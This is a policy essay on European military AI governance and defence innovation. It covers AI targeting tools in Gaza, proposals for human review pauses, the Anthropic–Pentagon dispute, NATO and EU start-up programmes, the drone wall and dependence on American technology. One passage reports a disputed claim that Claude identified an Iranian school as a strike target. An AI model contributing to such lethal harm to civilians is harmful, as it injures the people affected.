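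The estimate measures how fast the systems suggest targets, not how fast Israel strikes them. By the Israeli military's own count, it carried out a little more than twice as many strikes per day in late 2023 as in the 2021 Gaza conflict. More suggestions still mean more work for reviewers, and careful review was important because Gospel had a known flaw. An American group that studied its use in 2021 found that developers had trained it on examples of targets but not on examples that analysts had rejected, because the military had not kept them. Gospel therefore had little data from which to learn what a false target looks like.

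The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute the account of Lavender. They told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people soldiers may attack. They deny using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. Their directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

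The reply does not refute the sources, because officers may have skipped the careful checks that the rule required. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, judges that the evidence points to the Israeli military favouring speed over accuracy, but says nobody can fully test the claims without access to the Israeli systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The evidence supports Csernatoni's concern about hurried approval, but it doesn't establish how long a typical review took.

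Her evidence from Iran is thinner. She says the United States reportedly used large language models to process satellite images, assess intercepted signals and simulate battles, but she doesn't describe a strike that someone approved too quickly. Küsters and Conradie say it "appears increasingly certain" that Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, identified an Iranian school as a target for a US strike. Iranian media reported 175 deaths. One of the two articles they cite is headlined "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing", which suggests the cause is disputed.

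### Would deliberate pauses work?

Csernatoni wants armies to treat the time a person needs to assess and reject a recommendation as an advantage rather than a delay. She also wants enforceable European limits at every stage, from research and procurement to exports and military doctrine.

The United States, Britain and Russia have argued that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons. Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, largely agrees, because an army must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever software it uses. But she notes that states' duty under international law to review new weapons before use may not cover software that only recommends targets, such as Lavender. The law therefore does not clearly require anyone to test software that could lead to an unlawful strike. Governments could close this gap through their own purchasing rules and military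 orders, without a new treaty.

A general rule is harder to apply to missile defence, because a crew may have only minutes or seconds to respond. Csernatoni accepts this and argues only that "some targeting cycles must remain slow", without specifying which. A sensible rule would distinguish intercepting a missile from attacking a person. The +972 sources said the army tracked suspects and usually bombed them at home at night. An army that can wait for a suspect to come home usually has time for a proper review. Attacking a mobile rocket launcher that is about to drive away falls between these cases.

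Küsters and Conradie propose a minimum review period before anyone may act on a recommendation. If each review took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would require 167 hours, or about 21 analysts working one eight-hour shift. That is a small commitment for an army. But the extra time helps only if analysts can see the evidence behind a recommendation and reject the recommendation without being punished for slowing the operation.

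The objection that restraint helps adversaries is stronger. Rosen cites Kenneth Payne's argument that if AI could give an enemy a decisive advantage, the most responsible choice may sometimes be not to go beyond existing law. Küsters and Conradie likewise think that one-sided Western limits make strategic sense only alongside international commitments that each side can verify. Rosen thinks it is nearly impossible for outsiders to verify whether an army used AI in a strike. Yet Küsters and Conradie say that urgency did not prevent review in Gaza or in the Iranian school strike. If so, Europe would give up little by adopting pauses for such strikes without waiting for Russia. The case for waiting is much stronger for drones and air defence, where seconds matter.

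### Dependence on American companies

Csernatoni cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of a government rejecting limits. The company wanted guardrails against the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

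The ruling supports Csernatoni's view that limits on military AI need a basis in public law. A supplier's conditions last only as long as the customer accepts them, and in this case the customer treated the supplier's influence as a danger. European armies that use American models face a related problem, because they control neither the supplier's terms nor Washington's demands.

In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) extend this concern to cyberattacks by AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own. They want the EU to monitor such agents in real time, invest in AI defences and reduce its dependence on the most advanced American models. If European alternatives are weaker, however, replacing American models too early would leave defenders with worse tools than their attackers, so the investment would have to come first.

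## EU and NATO innovation programmes, 2021 to 2026

The European Defence Fund pays groups of companies for projects that take years, while Ukrainian units can change a drone within weeks. Starting in 2021, NATO and then the EU set up smaller programmes to bring start-ups into defence faster. In June 2026, Csernatoni asked what the new technology was for.

### NATO's accelerator and investment fund

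NATO leaders agreed in June 2021 to create the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which helps start-ups adapt dual-use technology for armed forces. DIANA publishes a list of military problems, and companies from any allied country can propose solutions. The companies it accepts receive €100,000, about six months of training and access to a network of test centres. The most promising can then win up to €300,000 more. DIANA takes no shares in the companies.

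DIANA accepted 44 companies from more than 1,300 applicants in its first round in 2023, and 150 from about 3,700 for 2026. The basic grants for all 150 total €15 million, less than the EDF awards to one average project. Each grant is enough to test a prototype but not to manufacture it, so a company still needs an order from armed forces. The allies recognised this problem in June 2025, when they agreed on a target of bringing new technology into service within 24 months. The number of start-ups DIANA accepts shows how much interest it attracts, but orders from armed forces would be better evidence of success.

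The NATO Innovation Fund invests in companies instead of giving them grants. Twenty-four allies have committed €1 billion over 15 years, or about €67 million a year. The United States, Canada and France did not join. The fund announced its first direct investments in 2024, including ARX Robotics, a German maker of ground robots, and Fractile, a British designer of AI chips. It later invested in Tekever, a Portuguese company whose surveillance drones Ukraine uses. Venture capital funds usually take a decade or more to show a return, so it is too early to judge this one's returns.

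The two programmes have different implications for European autonomy. DIANA supports American start-ups alongside European ones, while the Innovation Fund's money comes entirely from European allies and Türkiye. Csernatoni's June commentary is about the EU and discusses neither programme.

### The EU's programmes for small companies

The Commission launched the EU Defence Innovation Scheme in 2022 to help smaller companies enter the defence market. The scheme runs hackathons, coaches start-ups and funds small firms through special EDF calls. In *AI, drones, quantum*, Heinz and Batista Cabanas put its budget at €1.5 billion for 2025 to 2027. Most of this money comes from the EDF, so adding the two budgets would count it twice. A related Defence Equity Facility supports private funds that invest in defence companies. Heinz and Batista Cabanas put its size at €500 million, including private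 money it is supposed to attract.

BraveTech EU connects these programmes with Brave1, the Ukrainian government's platform for defence start-ups. The Commission and Ukraine announced it in July 2025 with a planned budget of €100 million, split equally between them. It was due to start with hackathons on problems from the front line and move on to larger grants in 2026. Ukrainian companies would gain access to European funding and factories, and European companies could test their products against enemy jamming. Private cooperation is also growing, and the EU's foreign policy chief, Kallas, counted more than 120 industrial partnerships between Ukrainian and European companies in *Informal Meeting of EU Ministers of Defence*.

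In November 2025 the Commission published a roadmap for transforming the defence industry, subtitled "Unleashing Disruptive Innovation for Defence Readiness". One result was the Programme for Agile and Rapid Defence Innovation (AGILE), which the Commission proposed in March 2026. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils ‘AGILE’ Fund designed to integrate disruptive technologies*, AGILE would have €115 million until the end of 2027 for 20 to 30 projects by companies in the EU, Norway and Ukraine, an average of about €4 million to €6 million each. Heinz and Batista Cabanas expect projects to receive €1 million to €5 million each, but 20 projects at €5 million would use only €100 million of the budget.

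AGILE would drop several of the EDF's rules. A single company could apply without finding partners in two other countries, and would get an answer within months. The EU could pay all eligible costs, including those for work already done. In return, armed forces should be able to use the technology within one to three years. The programme needed approval from the Parliament and the Council. The first calls were expected around 2027, which would leave little time to award the money before the pilot ends.

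The Eurodrone shows why the Commission wants a faster route. It was one of two projects that received EU money without competition in 2019 and 2020. Work on the idea began in 2014, and delivery has slipped to 2031. The head of the French air force called it "yesterday's drone that we can get tomorrow", and France told its partners in October 2025 that it intended to leave the programme.

But the EDF's slower rules have a purpose, because a government that has helped to pay for a prototype has some reason to buy the product. AGILE could pay for a prototype that no army has promised to order. AGILE is also small. Its €115 million is about a tenth of what the EDF awarded in 2026, and less than a thousandth of the €150 billion in loans that the EU offers governments for arms purchases through its Security Action for Europe (SAFE) programme.

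### The drone wall

The "drone wall" plan tested whether the EU could turn an idea into working equipment. The Baltic states wanted a chain of anti-drone defences along the border with Russia and Belarus, but the EU rejected their first proposal in spring 2025. A few hours after Russian drones crossed into Poland on the night of 9 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed the idea in her annual address to the European Parliament.

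*Building Europe's Drone Wall* (Johnson, 2025) explains that the wall would be a network of sensors, jammers and interceptors. Radars and microphones would detect a drone, software would track it across national borders, and the defenders would jam it or shoot it down. The economic case is strong because the fighter jets over Poland fired missiles that cost more than €400,000 each, while a Russian Shahed drone costs around $20,000 and the decoys Russia used that night cost even less.

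Larger countries farther from Russia were less enthusiastic about the drone wall. French President Emmanuel Macron said he was "wary" of the idea, and German Defence Minister Boris Pistorius said the wall would not be ready within three or four years. Ulrike Franke, a drone specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, thought the Commission's target of late 2027 was ambitious but possible, because many of the radars and other sensors already existed. But she objected to presenting the wall as an answer to every drone problem. The drones that appear over airports in Copenhagen or Berlin probably take off from nearby, so sensors on the Russian border would not detect them.

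The Commission broadened the drone wall after countries away from the border complained that it left them out. In October 2025 it became the European Drone Defence Initiative, the first of four flagship projects in a wider plan to prepare for war by 2030. DSEI's *EU unveils updated defence readiness roadmap* (2025) describes the initiative as a multi-layered system. The change won wider political support but gave the project more territory to cover. The deadline stayed at the end of 2027, and Vasques and Tidey (2025), in *EU plans functional 'drone wall' against Russia by end of 2027*, found no new financing in a leaked draft.

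In *Unity or Fragmentation?*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Vllasi and Scheidegger (2026) argue that small border states such as Estonia and Latvia built a working capability first and then sought EU money to expand it. Their main evidence is a September 2025 memorandum of understanding between two companies, Defsecintel Solutions and Origin Robotics, which needed no approval from Brussels. The memorandum shows that the companies intended to cooperate, but not that their equipment could stop a raid. It still supports the argument that a few threatened countries can start sooner than 27 governments can agree.

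Governments had not settled who would control the system. In June 2026 Euronews reported on an internal document in which governments agreed that they needed to coordinate more but disagreed about sharing information and keeping national control. Some larger countries also want to set their own standards and buy their own equipment. Vllasi and Scheidegger warn that this could produce incompatible systems on different parts of the same border. A drone crossing from the Latvian sector into the Lithuanian one might then have to be detected again. The system must also work with NATO, which has run its own operation against Russian drones, Eastern Sentry, since 2025.

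On 28 September 2026 the Council approved five European Defence Projects of Common Interest, a new kind of joint industrial project. They cover drones, the sea and seabed, space, air and missile defence, and the eastern border, according to The Brussels Times' *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security* (2026). Großwald's *Council Identifies the First Five European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026) reports that the drone project is called DECODER and that each project has 17 to 28 participants. The EU is providing €325 million for all five, while the planned cost of a single project is as high as €80 billion. Even if the largest project received the entire sum, it would cover only 0.4 per cent of the cost. National governments will have to fund nearly all the rest, so they will decide how much is built.

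Ten days later, Euronews' *Only a third of EU counter-drone programmes will deliver by 2030* (2026) described a confidential EU report that was bad news for the 2027 deadline. According to the report, investment in defences against drones had grown sixfold in 2025, but only a third of the programmes would deliver by 2030, partly because procurement was fragmented and industry was struggling to keep up with changes in drone technology. Haberler's *AB'nin İHA karşıtı programlarının üçte birinin 2030'a kadar sonuç vermesi bekleniyor* (2026) identified the European Defence Agency as the report's author and added that the count included very short-range air defence.

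The finding is based on the number of programmes, not the amount of equipment, so a few large programmes could protect much of the border even if many small ones run late. Some of the programmes may have started only with the new money in 2025. But even those have five years to deliver by 2030, and drone designs in Ukraine change many times in that period. Parts of the network may be working by the end of 2027, but a complete system looks unlikely.

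### Csernatoni's case for a strategy

Csernatoni's June 2026 commentary accepts that Europe needs defences against drones and better protection for its eastern border and satellites. But she criticises the EU for not saying which conflicts it is preparing for, what military effects it wants or which political limits it means to keep. The flagship projects, two of which have "shield" in their names, focus more on how Europe might absorb an attack than on how it would keep the initiative afterwards. "A shield is a posture, not a strategy," she writes. She thinks that without a clearer idea of its aims, the EU will fund visible responses and leave the underlying problem unaddressed.

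The drone wall supports part of this criticism. The original Baltic plan was designed for a specific threat, and it became vaguer as the Commission added airports and countries far from Russia. But the threat was always clear, and the delays came from separate purchasing, disputes over control and a lack of new money. A strategy could have helped governments choose priorities, though it would not have made them buy the same radar.

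Her second concern is that the EU handles civilian and military technology separately. It regulates civilian AI to protect fundamental rights, and promotes military innovation under different rules. Yet the same AI model can automate office work and help an intelligence officer choose targets. She thinks Europe lacks *strategic conversion*, the ability to responsibly turn commercial inventions into military equipment and bring advances in defence back into the civilian economy.

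If a company makes drones that map farmland, an army could adapt their navigation software to work under jamming. The improved software could later guide rescue drones where there is no satellite signal. Csernatoni wants limits on such exchanges, so that the EU does not "turn every start-up, lab, and data space into a defense asset". One limit might stop the army from using data the company had collected from farmers.

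The Commission's 2021 action plan already promised this two-way movement through spin-ins and spin-offs, and DIANA and AGILE are both ways of bringing civilian technology into armed forces. Her proposal is new in insisting on limits and accountability. She doesn't say who would set the limits or how to measure successful conversion, so for now the proposal is more a goal than a policy.

She also returns in the commentary to her concern about hurried decisions, arguing that Europe should decide which forms of human judgement it will protect before it fields faster systems. The best argument for settling some questions early is that an army can add a radar to a network later, but will find it much harder to add a pause for human review to a system designed to work without one.

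### Dependence on American technology

Csernatoni considers dependence the harder problem. European armed forces often rely on American platforms, GPS and data systems, and most general-purpose AI models used in Europe come from elsewhere. She writes that around 80 per cent of digital infrastructure is imported, citing only "some estimates". The figure probably comes from a Commission estimate, repeated in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, that the EU relies on foreign countries for over 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. That estimate covers more than infrastructure and describes the whole economy, so it supports her general point but does not show which military systems would stop working if an American supplier withdrew.

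She wants the new security strategy to be selective, identifying where Europe needs its own computing power for defence or its own AI models, where it must have guaranteed access to satellites and communications, and where trusted foreign partners are good enough. Two events in 2026 showed why such a list would be useful.

In June, the United States restricted foreign access to advanced American AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Tevian Thomson, writing for the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026), says the restrictions deepened European doubts about American suppliers. The Dutch state secretary for defence has called for a full alternative to Palantir.

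The second involved Starlink. Limits on Russian use of the network had helped Ukraine in February, but by November Ukraine faced restrictions too. Dempsey (2026), in *Starlink Should Make Europe Act Strategically*, writes that Elon Musk, who founded Starlink's parent company SpaceX, twice in six weeks used his influence to slow the service Ukraine relies on to intercept Russian drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the restrictions were helping Russia kill more Ukrainians, and Ukrainian officials believed that President Donald Trump was using them to force concessions in peace talks. Europe would have had no say in the decision, whether it came from Musk or the White House.

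Dempsey asks what would happen if someone restricted Starlink while a NATO ally was under attack. The question applies Csernatoni's test of whether Europe could keep operating when a supplier becomes unreliable. Ukraine's experience suggests that a supplier can do harm without switching off a service, because a slower connection can be enough when operators are chasing drones.

Dempsey is less confident than Csernatoni that Europe will act. Several companies are working on alternatives to Starlink, but she thinks they lack money, scale, know-how, speed, cooperation and political support. She recalls the years of quarrels over Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and the recent collapse of a €100 billion Franco-German fighter project after disputes over leadership and costs. In her view, Europe already knows what it needs, but national interests prevent it from achieving it. If so,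 a better strategy may not be enough. Galileo also gives some reason for hope, since Europe did eventually build it and no longer has to depend on GPS alone.

### Has the new security strategy answered her?

Csernatoni addressed her demands to a European security strategy that the Commission was then drafting. Pierre Vimont, a former senior EU diplomat, wrote in Carnegie Europe's *European Security Strategy* (2026) that it was due in time for von der Leyen's State of the Union speech in September 2026. He warned that earlier EU strategies had often been superficial because governments were afraid to name their adversaries. He also reported that many governments suspected the Commission of using the new strategy to extend its powers and justify new spending.

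In the speech on 16 September, von der Leyen said that Europe had raised defence spending by almost 80 per cent in five years. She backed a European Security Council that would bring EU leaders together with those of Britain, Norway, Ukraine and Canada, as The Straits Times' *EU's von der Leyen backs European Security Council and 'playbook' against sabotage* (2026) reports. She also proposed an emergency protocol modelled on NATO's Article 4, under which allies consult when one feels threatened. Another proposal was a way to finance "strategic enablers", which usually means support such as satellite intelligence and air transport, for which Europe relies heavily on the United States. None of these proposals had a date or a legal basis, according to Großwald's *Von der Leyen Proposes a European Article 4, a European Security Council* (2026).

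It is unclear whether the Commission has since published the strategy. The September proposals address little of Csernatoni's criticism. A council and an emergency protocol would establish who meets in a crisis. Paying for enablers could reduce one kind of dependence on the United States, but would not determine which AI models or computing systems Europe must control, or what limits should apply to them.

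### Other priorities

Many governments still hold that choices about military capabilities belong to them and to NATO, and have acted on that view. In September the EU's diplomatic service dropped a new high-level defence group under pressure from member states, according to Euronews' *EU diplomatic service scraps new high-level defence group* (2026). The treaties largely support these governments' view, and an EU document setting out a separate theory of war would either repeat NATO's plans or compete with them.

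This objection is stronger against Csernatoni's request that the EU say which wars it is preparing for than against her other demands. NATO does not write the EU's industrial policy, fund its chip factories or regulate its civilian AI, so the EU must itself decide which technologies to support and under what conditions. Csernatoni suggests a similar division of labour when she asks that the strategy define the EU's role in creating the industrial and regulatory conditions for defence.

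Others would rather carry out existing plans than write another. Friends of Europe's *Clearing the Skies* (2026) records repeated unease at a May meeting on drone defence about "initiative overload". Dovilė Šakalienė, a former Lithuanian defence minister, complained in 2025 that Europe had many names for its projects and wished it had as much money. The record on drones supports this view, because governments already know the threat and most of the remedies. But Csernatoni could reply that overload happens when nobody has ranked the programmes. A short list of priorities, each with a budget and a responsible government, would probably help both sides.

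ICDS gives more weight to speed. In the centre's November brief *Europeanising NATO* (2026), Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder argue that European allies must be able to use military AI, including the most advanced models, without the United States. They want an entire European AI ecosystem and faster adoption that is also coherent and safe. They share Csernatoni's worry about American suppliers. They note that Washington now puts speed ahead of many of the principles NATO allies had agreed on, so European armies can no longer assume American systems will follow those principles.

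The disagreement is over how much Europe should build. Csernatoni would accept foreign technology wherever Europe could manage without it in a crisis. An entire ecosystem would need chips, data centres, models and applications, but Thomson's brief accepts that uninterrupted access to one of these layers can substitute for owning it. The June restrictions and the Starlink dispute make such access harder to count on. Europe could still buy most of its technology abroad, but relying on a contract with an American company for systems it needs in the first days of a war is risky unless a European replacement is ready.
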